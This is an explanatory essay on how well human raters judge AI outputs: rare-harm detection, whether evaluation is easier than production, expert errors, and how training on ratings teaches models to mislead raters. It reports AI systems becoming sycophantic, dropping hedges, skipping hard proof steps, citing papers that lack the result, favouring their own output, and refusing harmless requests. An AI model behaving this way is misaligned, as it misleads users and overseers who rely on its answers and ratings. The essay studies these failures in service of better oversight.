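Concept change is the less dependable of the two effects. It occurs reliably for vague categories such as "blue", but results are mixed when the right answer is clearer. The largest experiment, reported in *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), collected more than 300,000 decisions from 803 people about whether skin lesions were cancerous. With feedback, people missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Without feedback, the average criterion moved from 0.34 to 0.31 as prevalence fell from 50% to 20%, a slight widening of what people counted as cancerous that could easily be chance. The blood-cell experiment also found no significant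 change without feedback.

Raters of AI outputs seldom learn the right answer after each item, but they can still show the low-prevalence effect if they learn in other ways that harm is rare. In earlier work with blood cells, Trueblood and colleagues told people the prevalence before each batch, and the effect appeared without any feedback. The effect of feedback can also carry over to later work. In the skin study, people who had finished a batch with rare cancers and feedback were more cautious about reporting cancer in their next batch, and the length of the gap between batches made no significant difference. A rater who trained on mostly harmless examples, with corrections, may likewise be more cautious about reporting harm in the real work.

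### Counting harms as a model improves

Developers may want to know whether a new model is less harmful than the old one, and the obvious measure is how many outputs raters flag. Suppose the old model produced 1,000 harmful outputs in 10,000 and the new one produces 100 in 10,000. The table uses the same rater as before, with a sensitivity of 2.

| Model | Criterion | Outputs flagged | Harmful outputs passed |
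|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 2,270 | 159 |
| New, unchanged criterion | 0 | 1,650 | 16 |
| New, low-prevalence effect | 0.6 | 610 | 34 |
| New, concept change | -0.3 | 2,490 | 10 |

Harm has fallen by 90% in the three lower rows. The number of flags falls by 27% if the rater's criterion stays the same and by 73% under the low-prevalence effect. Under concept change it rises by 10%, so the safer model looks worse. For the low-prevalence effect, the criterion shifts by 0.6, as it did among the blood-cell novices. The shift of -0.3 for concept change is hypothetical, and larger than either medical experiment found.

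The two effects would also push training in different directions. If raters approve rare harmful outputs, a reward model trained on their ratings learns to score such outputs as acceptable. If they flag ever milder outputs, the AI being trained may learn to refuse harmless requests. Broadening what counts as harmful is not always a mistake, since a developer may want stricter standards as the worst outputs disappear. But that should be a deliberate choice, and until someone makes it, ratings from different years are not comparable.

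### Probe items and bursts

One way to counter the low-prevalence effect is to make targets less rare. A supervisor can slip in probe items, which contain a known target, and tell the rater afterwards whether they caught it. Probe items can also measure a rater's accuracy, but here they are meant to keep the rater alert.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Some students also saw 50 probe displays scattered among the ordinary ones, while others saw a single burst of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T. Both methods raised the detection rate on the ordinary displays by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

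Peltier and Becker (2017) point out in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that bursts in earlier experiments led people to find more rare targets but also to raise more false alarms. This suggests that the bursts only made people more willing to report a target, not better at recognizing one. The newer experiment had little room to detect an increase in false alarms because hardly anyone mistakes an L for a T, whereas harmful text is usually more ambiguous.

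A more serious limit appeared when people searched for two targets, a T and an O. If all the probes contained one letter, people got no better at detecting the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that probes drew people's gaze towards shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the probes, which may explain this. If the same holds for text, planting insults in a rater's queue would not help the rater notice a dangerous drug dose.

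Probes also have to be numerous. The 50 scattered probes raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If 1% of a model's outputs are harmful, a developer would have to add about 3,200 harmful outputs to every 10,000 the model produces to reach 25%. Raters would spend a quarter of their time on added outputs that reveal nothing new about the model, and many of these would be unpleasant to read.

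Airports already do something similar with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard go back for training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system had better detection than those without it. The screeners also found the work more engaging. Detailed performance data are secret, so outsiders can't tell which settings work best.

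An easier option is to choose the training batch carefully. In the skin study, training people with feedback on a batch that was 50% cancers made them more likely to report cancer in the next batch. A developer could similarly train raters on a batch rich in harmful outputs before they start on the real stream. The raters would then flag more outputs, but false alarms would rise too, because the same study found that training had little or no effect on how well people told cancers from non-cancers.

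False feedback works in much the same way. When Schwark and colleagues told searchers that they had missed targets on a fifth of the displays they had correctly called empty, the searchers found more targets and raised more false alarms. Raters who discovered the deception would have reason to distrust all later feedback.

### Second readers and better questions

A second rater adds information as well as changing the criterion. Suppose two raters with the strict criterion of 1 each read all 10,000 outputs, and the developer acts if either flags one. If their errors are independent, they catch 75 of the 100 harmful outputs, with about 445 false alarms. A single rater could also catch 75 by lowering the criterion to about 0.33, but would raise about 920 false alarms. Using two raters doubles the amount of reading. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, since both raters know that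 harm is rare and may skim the same dull passages. Experiments on whether double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect have given conflicting results.

Taylor and colleagues removed the low-prevalence effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target, rather than asking whether a target was present. People often picked the real target when there was one. This method might suit raters, who could choose the most worrying answer in a batch of 20, but somebody would still have to decide whether that answer was harmful. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a decision like this as a second step, the effect returned.

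Many other remedies have failed. The review by Becker and colleagues lists enforced delays before answering, showing half the display at a time, filming the searchers, and using an eye tracker to show them which areas they had not looked at. A minimum reading time for raters is therefore unlikely to be enough.

### Attention and vigilance

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, think that lapses of attention explain much of the low-prevalence effect. They had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a T, which appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the person had just been thinking about the task or about something else.

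People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to most of their statistical models. Models without prevalence often fitted best, but usually by a small margin, so the researchers conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too.

Mind wandering may not be the reason people miss rare targets. If long runs of displays without a T made minds wander, the low-prevalence group should have reported more wandering after those displays, but the data showed a clear difference only after displays with a T. Distraction should also make people worse at telling targets from other items, yet Caruso and colleagues found that rarity mostly changes the criterion, which is how readily people report a target. The explanation matters for raters because breaks and shorter shifts might fix inattention but would not change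 a rater's belief that harm is rare.

Another option is to select raters who are good at spotting rare items. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a search task in which 10% of displays had a target, along with a set of short tests. Scores on a 15-minute vigilance test correlated only weakly with success on the rare targets (r = 0.29). The best predictor among the tests was performance on the same search with targets in half the displays (r = 0.67). A developer could therefore test applicants on a small batch with many harmful outputs instead of waiting for rare ones to turn up. Students who took longer before declaring a display empty also found more of the rare targets (r = 0.79), so paying raters by the item may discourage the slower checking that goes with finding them.

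### From images to text

Nearly all this evidence comes from pictures. The low-prevalence effect appears with letters, luggage, blood cells, faces, fingerprints and road hazards, so it probably occurs in reading too. But a chatbot's answer differs from an X-ray in ways that could change the result. Harm in text is often a matter of opinion and raters seldom get feedback, both of which favour concept change. Few experiments have tested prevalence below 1%, and serious harms from a well-trained model may be far rarer. The findings plausibly apply to people who check mostly correct AI answers, but the case for this rests on analogy.

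In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) tested concept change more directly, using text. They asked 138 students whether each of 240 short statements about a person described part of a mental illness. The statements, which 1,031 people in Germany had already rated, ranged from clear symptoms to harmless habits such as noisy eating. For about half the students, clear symptoms made up a third of the statements throughout. For the rest, the share fell to about 4%, and these students became more likely to call statements signs of illness, particularly ambiguous ones. The effect was small, and the experiment had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it needs replication. The students also didn't practise with a written standard, as professional raters usually do.

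For an early AI safety paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a filter for a model that continued fan fiction by one sentence. The filter had to block any sentence that introduced an injury. Only 2.4% of 100,033 randomly drawn continuations did, so to collect enough examples for training, the researchers searched for stories with telltale words, such as "sliced" near a weapon and away from any mention of food. They also let contractors answer "Unsure" and counted that answer as an injury, which lowered the criterion for labeling a sentence as an injury without asking contractors to change their own.

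Two contractors labelled every item in the test set, and a more trusted person settled disagreements. The contractors disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary items and 10.2% of items that people had written to fool the filter. The 0.39% amounts to 391 items, compared with only 2,447 that ended up with the label "injurious". Nobody rechecked an item if both contractors overlooked an injury in it. The project did not vary how common injuries were, so its results can't show whether rarity made the contractors miss more of them.

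The final filter missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries and blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences. These rates give a sensitivity of about 3.8 and a criterion of about -1.2 by the formulas above. Such a low criterion was acceptable because the story model could generate a replacement, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A human rater who flagged a quarter of all harmless outputs would create far more work.

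In random samples, the best filter missed 2 injuries in 100,033 items and the worst missed 3, so the samples barely distinguished good filters from bad ones. The researchers therefore paid contractors to look for injuries that the filter would accept, using a tool that suggested replacement words. Contractors took 13 minutes on average to find one against the first filter and 26 minutes against the last. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team conceded that it had not achieved its original aim of a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell.

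Most of the failures the contractors found were borderline cases, such as a line implying that someone had died long ago. One of the researchers used the same tool for about an hour and got the filter to accept a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that people who search for rare failures need better training to cover more of the possibilities.

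## When people can judge work they could not produce

A rater can read a whole output and still be unable to tell whether it is right, because the work is beyond their ability. Plans for supervising more capable models therefore depend on how much easier it is to evaluate work than to produce it.

### The case that evaluating is easier

The best-known statement of the optimistic view is OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). Jan Leike, who then led the company's alignment team, and two colleagues wanted AI models to take over most research on making AI systems act as people intend, with people reviewing the results. They favored this plan because they believed that evaluating such research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with help from AI. Leike defended the claim later that year in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that football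 spectators can see who is winning although they could not play at that level, and that buyers can compare two smartphones they could not build.

Meta's researchers argued in their 2023 Llama 2 paper that a model trained to imitate people's written answers learns from the poor ones too, and can't become much better than the best writers. They said raters can still judge which of two answers is better when they couldn't have written either. They compared this to criticising art without being an accomplished artist.

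Computer science offers precise examples of problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but anyone who is given them can check the answer in a split second. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (Wei) adds sudoku, where a solver may have to try many combinations but a checker only has to look at the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

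Problems like these belong to a class called NP. Every "yes" answer to an NP problem has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve that quickly. Leike points out that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some answers are much easier to check than to find. But NP includes only problems that have a quick check, so this belief doesn't show how many real tasks have one.

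Leike's best evidence from ordinary work comes from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that sent some papers to two separate committees. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees made the same decision on 77% of papers. Much of this agreement could occur by chance, because most submissions are rejected. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5%. The real committees did better than that, but if they each accept a quarter and agree on 77%, each would still reject nearly half the papers the other accepts.

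### The objection that flaws can stay hidden

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws he would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects the same of research delegated to AI, because the people who commission it won't know what to look for.

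Leike himself gives nutritional supplements as an example of this. They often lack the ingredients or the benefits their makers claim, and a buyer without laboratory equipment can't tell. Leike and Wentworth disagree about whether most work is more like phones or more like supplements. Wentworth says his view is testable but would take a lot of work to test, since someone would have to research a great many objects. One commenter has had the opposite experience and says that when they look into popular products, they mostly discover clever features they had missed.

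An example from computing supports Wentworth. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. Someone checking programs has to handle any program they are given and can't keep to the kinds they understand, as a writer can.

The strongest reply is that raters can reject whatever they can't follow. If a contractor delivers a program that halts only for some obscure mathematical reason, the customer can ask for a simpler one. This protects raters who know they don't understand, but it doesn't help in the dangerous cases, where a rater is confident and wrong. Raters who reject everything hard to follow will also reject some of the best work, which matters more as models improve.

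In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike also argues that people are poor at finding bugs in code but find it much easier to say whether a suspected bug is real once someone points it out. A correct bug report is a short proof that the code is flawed. There is usually no equally short proof that code has no bugs, and fixing one reported bug after another doesn't establish that none remain. The argument therefore supports giving raters assistants more than it supports trusting raters alone.

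Leike also argues that if nobody could recognise a good solution to the alignment problem, human research on it would fail too, because a person who found a solution could not convince anyone else. This is a good answer to the claim that evaluation is hopeless, but a weaker one to the claim that it is slow and often wrong. Many human fields make progress even though their evaluation is slow and often wrong, but an AI that produces research quickly would leave less time for errors to surface.

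The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Leike accepts that inputs designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate, and that if reviewers can't safely run code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In the discussion of *Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach*, he agreed that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written alignment proposals from ones that only look good. Wentworth thinks there is a significant probability that handing most alignment work to AI would succeed, though he doesn't expect it to work as a rule. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* adds that selecting proposals because they look promising to reviewers also selects the ones that fool them.

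### What makes work checkable

*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* observes that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. The same is true of other work, and four features of a task explain much of the difference.

| Work to judge | Is there a short certificate? | Can a rater check the parts separately? | Is the outcome visible? | How soon does the rater learn the truth? |
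|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime factors of a number | Yes | No need | Yes | At once |
| Mathematical proof | Seldom | Yes, step by step | No | When another expert finds an error |
| Code for a website | For a bug, but not for the absence of bugs | Partly | Yes for normal use, no for security | Within hours, or after an attack |
| Move in a game of go | No | No | Only the result of the game | Within hours |
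| Idea for a research project | No | Partly | Only if someone carries it out | After months, if ever |

A certificate is only useful if the rater can say exactly what it should certify. Wentworth imagines an AI giving him a proof that a particular fridge is the best one for him. He couldn't check the proof, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether it describes them correctly.

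A rater who can't check the parts separately may learn little even from a clear outcome. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs correctly. When it fails, he can't tell whether his own part was at fault. If each part has a 99% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the product fails 63% of the time, and learning that it failed raises the chance that a given part was faulty only from 1% to 1.6%. A rater who scored each worker by the result would learn very slowly which workers were good.

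Seeing the results of an output helps a rater judge it, and quick feedback helps the rater judge later outputs better. A manager who approves a marketing plan and moves to another company before the sales figures arrive gets neither. After twenty years of this, the manager may be no better at approving plans.

### Why experience may not carry over

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main psychological findings on when experience makes people good judges. Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that expert intuition is valid when the field has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice with feedback to learn them. Shanteau (1992) similarly found experts most competent where they can break a problem into parts, verify answers against a standard and get regular feedback. Expertise tends to fail where these conditions are missing,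 as in long-range political prediction.

These conditions concern the cases that an expert learnt from. A physicist who has marked hundreds of students' calculations may come to trust neat notation and a sensible derivation, because students who manage those usually get the rest right. But a language model can write a neat, sensible-looking derivation around a wrong formula, so these cues may not be reliable for its answers. The physicist will find this out only through feedback on those answers, and until then may feel as confident as ever because they look familiar.

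Some of the physicist's skill does carry over. Substituting the answer back into the equation tests it equally well whoever wrote it, though this takes longer than a glance. An expert judging unfamiliar work can therefore rely more safely on checks that would expose an error in anyone's work than on an impression of quality.

Written standards can make experts more consistent. Goldfarb and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that builds such evaluations, had two experts apply written standards to AI news reporting. The experts' agreement on neutrality was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But news is familiar material, and standards that experts derive from familiar work could leave out what is new in unfamiliar work.

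### Rejecting correct work

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a go program built by Google DeepMind, played its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. AlphaGo had calculated the chance of a human choosing the move at about one in 10,000. One commentator, a top-ranked professional, called the move very strange, and his co-presenter thought it was a mistake. Lee took well over ten minutes to reply, and AlphaGo went on to win the game.

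OpenAI's 2022 plan cites move 37 as an example of the creative solutions that oversight methods need to handle. The move is good evidence that experts can mistake an excellent output for an error, but it is a single case. AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that the move was good, because the result depended on many moves. The move was also both rare and made by a superhuman player, and either could explain the commentators' surprise. Fan Hui, a professional who had already lost to AlphaGo, soon came to admire the move. His experience of playing the program may have helped, or he may just have been quicker to see the move's purpose.

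More recently, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations, with written answer keys, from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The organisers converted formulas into numbers so that a program could compare the specialists' answers with the models'.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at first appeared to have got several problems wrong. When the organisers looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions that nobody had noticed until Astra's answers differed. In every case, the corrected solution matched Astra's, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50. The specialists knew their subjects and had worked the problems out themselves, so a lack of expertise can't explain their errors.

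Errors in answer keys matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of a key is wrong and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. If the model is right half the time, only about 4% of the answers the key rejects are actually right. If the model is right 98% of the time, about two thirds of the rejected answers are right, so training the model against that key would mostly penalize it for correct answers.

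Chandra and colleagues found these errors because they re-examined the cases where the model and the answer key disagreed. This check would miss an error in the key that the model also made, for instance because both relied on the same faulty paper. The method also needs specialists who are willing to reopen their own work. Chandra and colleagues could settle which answer was right by recalculating, which a go commentator could not do with move 37.

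Comparing work with a reference can also mislead an AI grader. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge looked for errors in AI-written proofs by comparing them with a human author's proofs. It flagged three because they left out a case that the human had included. Two experts with mathematical training found that these three proved exactly what the statement asked, so the extra case was unnecessary. The experts could correct these false alarms because the statement specified what a complete proof needed. They confirmed 26 other errors.

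Experts can also recognise unfamiliar work as good. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems in mathematics. One system solved a problem about random processes using a different method from the human solution, and the method impressed the referees. The referees could check the reasoning in the proof, whereas AlphaGo gave the go commentators no reasons for its move. This probably explains much of the difference between the two groups' reactions, though the referees also had far more time.

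### Missing a flaw

First Proof also shows how much work finding flaws takes. The organisers recruited 30 experts in the relevant fields, assigned two or three to each of 39 AI-written proofs, and hid which system had written each one. The experts met in person for two days and gave correctness the most weight. Seven of the ten problems had at least one proof that passed with no more than minor corrections.

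The referees repeatedly found that AI systems had written out the routine parts of an argument in careful detail and skipped over the hardest steps. In some proofs, the systems called a crucial claim standard without justifying it, or cited papers that didn't contain the result. This can mislead experienced readers, because a human author who is careful with the easy steps has usually been careful with the hard ones, and that inference is unsafe for these proofs. The referees noticed the gaps because they knew which steps were hard, but a mathematician from another field might have been reassured by the detail.

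Specialists still disagreed about many of the proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test set built from the referees' reports. The test set excludes one system, whose proofs had many errors each, and includes only proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of about 30 proofs, 13 of them flawed and three correct. The referees graded on a four-level scale, so some disagreements may have been about how much repair a proof needed. If they disagreed about whether a proof was sound, at least one of them was wrong. The reports can't show how many flaws no referee caught, and excluding the disputed proofs makes the referees' judgments look more certain than they were.

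Reading a bad proof takes an expert's time even when the expert judges it correctly. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, is designed to include the burden of reading incorrect proofs in the evaluation. This is sensible because a system that solves half its problems but whose wrong proofs are hard to detect may be less useful than one that solves fewer and reports when it has not found a proof.

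Reviewers can't detect some flaws just by reading. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 79 language technology researchers blindly review project ideas from experts and from an AI model. On average, reviewers rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' 4.84. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

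Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The first reviewers had therefore overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones, at least judging by how the projects turned out. The model that produced the ideas is now two years old, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. It is stronger evidence about the reviewers, who had to predict how an experiment would go from only a description.

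The final papers are also an imperfect measure of the ideas. A good idea can fail when someone who didn't think of it carries it out, and the second group of reviewers was still giving opinions. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI's ideas went to weaker researchers. Carrying out the ideas took at least 4,300 hours of work and gave reviewers evidence that they could not have gotten from more careful reading.

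### Telling excellent work from very good work

A rater who can spot every serious flaw may still be unable to choose among the outputs that have none. Developers need raters who can make that choice when selecting the best of many strong answers.

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, tested whether their company's package of research instructions improved AI-written plans for a lung cancer study. Two experts scored 21 plans on a scale from 1 to 7 without knowing how the AI had produced them. Plans written with the package averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11, a difference of 0.39 points. The two experts' scores for the same plan differed by more than that, 0.67 points on average.

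The experts' intraclass correlation was -0.15. This statistic is 1 when raters agree exactly on each plan's score, and around 0 when two scores for the same plan are no more alike than scores for different plans. The ratings therefore give almost no indication of which plan was best. The plans may have been about equally good, or they may have differed in ways the experts couldn't see or didn't agree on. Yao and colleagues did not check whether the proposed biology was valid, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

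Noise of this size is a bigger problem for choosing one plan than for comparing two methods. If the true difference between the methods were 0.39 points and the scores kept the same spread, about 30 plans per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer could then learn which method was better on average but still have little idea which plan to use.

Less expert raters can also respond to different qualities than experts do. Four reviewers with some biomedical background scored the same plans. For one model, Kimi K2.6, they rated the plans written with the package 1.68 points higher, while the experts saw no difference. The comparison had only one plan in one group and two in the other, so the result could easily be chance. Yao and colleagues suggest that the package made the plans more readable and better organised without addressing the experts' concerns about evidence and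 validation.

Experts judge outputs better when the outputs differ more. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 tasks based on cases from their own careers. Six AI models answered the tasks, and two experts graded each answer. Grading the six answers to one task took about five hours. On 33 tasks, the expert who wrote the task also answered it, and the graders didn't know which answer was the human one. They ranked it first 74% of the time, compared with 14% if they had chosen at random among the seven answers.

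The experts had an advantage in this comparison. Each task's author had rewritten it, about 30 times on average, until a smaller AI model satisfied no more than 60% of the author's own checklist. This partly explains the models' low checklist scores. The graders' preference for the human answers is harder to dismiss because they ranked whole answers, though they may have recognised a human style.

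The same graders agreed less about the rest of the order. The correlation between two graders' rankings, Kendall's τ, was 0.34. If there are no ties, this means two graders put a given pair of answers in the same order 67% of the time, or (1 + τ)/2. On the checklists τ was 0.43, or about 72%. These agreement rates are similar to those for ordinary chatbot answers, even though the EuroExec graders were specialists who spent hours on each task. However, the specialists were also judging much harder work.

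Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested AI models on the kind of work its own staff do. In the first round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models averaged 65% when graders applied the standards they expect of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

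*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round, in which none of six newer models met the standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of automatic benchmarks. The graders detected a large difference that the benchmarks did not show. They could also tell that the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. When the models acted as judges, they preferred their own output to better human work.

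Epoch's graders were well placed to judge the outputs because they know what the work is for, do similar work themselves, and have human examples for comparison. The same is true of the EuroExec experts. In both projects the best people were still ahead of the models, so neither project can show how well the graders would rank outputs better than anything their colleagues had produced.

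## How training on ratings teaches models to mislead raters

A rater's mistake does more damage when a developer trains a model on it. Training makes approved kinds of output more common, including those that raters approved for the wrong reasons, so raters then see more of what misleads them. Picking the top-scored output from a fixed set also favours overrated outputs, but training changes what the model writes, so even a typical output may mislead.

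### How a sign of quality stops working

Raters seldom have time to check everything, so they also rely on signs of quality, such as whether an answer cites a source. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 80% of the correct ones cite a source but only 20% of the wrong ones do. A rater who approves answers that cite a source and rejects the rest will be right 80% of the time.

The developer then trains the model on these approvals. The model can get more of them by being correct more often or by citing sources more often, and citing is usually easier to learn. Suppose that after training half the answers are still wrong, but 95% of both correct and wrong answers cite a source. The rater now approves 95% of answers instead of 50%, and is right only half the time. The false acceptance rate has risen from 20% to 95%, although the rater judges exactly as before. The model need not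 intend to deceive, since training strengthens whatever behavior led to approval.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's view even when it is wrong. It proves that the best policy under the drift penalty is more sycophantic than the starting model exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its corrections. As before, r is an answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty.

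The table applies this to two invented cases in which the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time. In case A, every agreeing answer scores 0.1 more than every correction. In case B, every correction scores 0.5, one in 100 agreeing answers scores 1, and the rest of the agreeing answers score 0.

| Drift penalty β | Agreement after training, case A | Agreement after training, case B |
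|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (light training) | 29% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 27% |
| 0.05 (heavy training) | 65% | 98% |

In case B, corrections score far higher on average, and light training removes most of the sycophancy. Heavy training brings it back, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the few agreeing answers with top scores. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would wrongly conclude that the ratings were safe to train on.

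A reward model learns its scores from raters' choices. If it matches those choices perfectly, it gives agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections only when the raters' average log-odds favour agreement. Raters can prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs without meeting this condition. If they prefer it 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 99% of the time on the tenth, corrections still score higher on average.

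Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

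The same paper derives a remedy, a fixed penalty for answers that endorse a false belief. In case A the right penalty is 0.1. But the developer has to know which beliefs are false, and on questions that raters can't check, perhaps nobody does.

### What raters reward

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from people who compared answers by two chatbots with web access. Voters tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, an AI model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim. In the paper's Bradley-Terry model, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones had 0.273. One more normalised unit of either kind would give an answer about a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. These are correlations, so the answers with irrelevant citations may have been better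 in some other way.

Specialists seem to have different preferences. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who judged answers to scientific questions and could consult the cited sources. For each standard deviation by which an answer's citation count rose relative to its rival's, its chance of being preferred fell by 3.5 percentage points. A similar increase in the variety of sources raised that chance by 1.8 points, and length made no significant difference. Researchers may know the literature well enough to see when a citation adds nothing, but the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure that this explains the difference.

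In the general preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the chosen answers were also only slightly longer than the rejected ones. But a modest preference among raters can become a strong one in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked at 2,500 examples from a widely used training set. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used technical jargon.

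The researchers then rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, such as padding, jargon or vagueness, and kept the rest as similar as they could. On average, people slightly disliked the added features (a correlation of -0.12), while a strong reward model tended to score answers with them higher (+0.36). In ordinary data, raters may choose structured answers because those answers are also better organised or more complete. A reward model trained only on those choices can learn to reward the structure itself. So a model can learn to treat superficial features as signs of quality, even when raters would reject those features if nothing else about the answer improved.

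Confident wording can also make people more likely to accept wrong statements. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) found that people accepted 59% of an AI's wrong statements when they were stated plainly, but 34% when the researchers added hedges to exactly those statements. Training a model on acceptance would therefore reward it for dropping its hedges. When the hedges were instead placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 fell on correct statements, and people became no better at telling right from wrong. The experiment had only 36 wrong statements, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that features such as a confident tone and emojis may sway voters on the French government's chatbot comparison site, but it does not measure their effect.

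The appeal of agreement may depend on whose view the answer supports. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment with hypothetical conflicts between people. Sycophantic answers raised participants' ratings of quality by 0.63 points and their belief that they were in the right by 2.08 points, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34 points. By contrast, when Bharadwaj and colleagues had people compare answers to someone else's opinionated question, the participants chose the sycophantic version only about half the time.

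This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that ratings favour agreement more when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. The two experiments used different tasks, so they don't test the conjecture properly. If it is right, developers could reduce sycophancy by having other people rate the answers, though they would know less about what the user wanted.

Heavy workloads probably make raters rely on such signs more. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators leaned more on fluency and plausible citations as tasks became denser. The researchers changed the scoring forms along with the tasks, so this small study can't separate their effects.

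### Raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model with RLHF makes people worse at judging its outputs. They used small versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder that are now several generations old, but the experiment is still useful because raters judged outputs from before and after training, and their judgments could be checked against ground truth.

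In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right, so they could consult the passage but not read all of it. The 35 raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The correct answers came from three to five people who had no time limit.

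In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. A program counted as correct if it passed all its tests in the dataset, an average of 34 per program. In both tasks, the researchers paid raters more for correct verdicts. They had dropped careless applicants after a practice round. Raters did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

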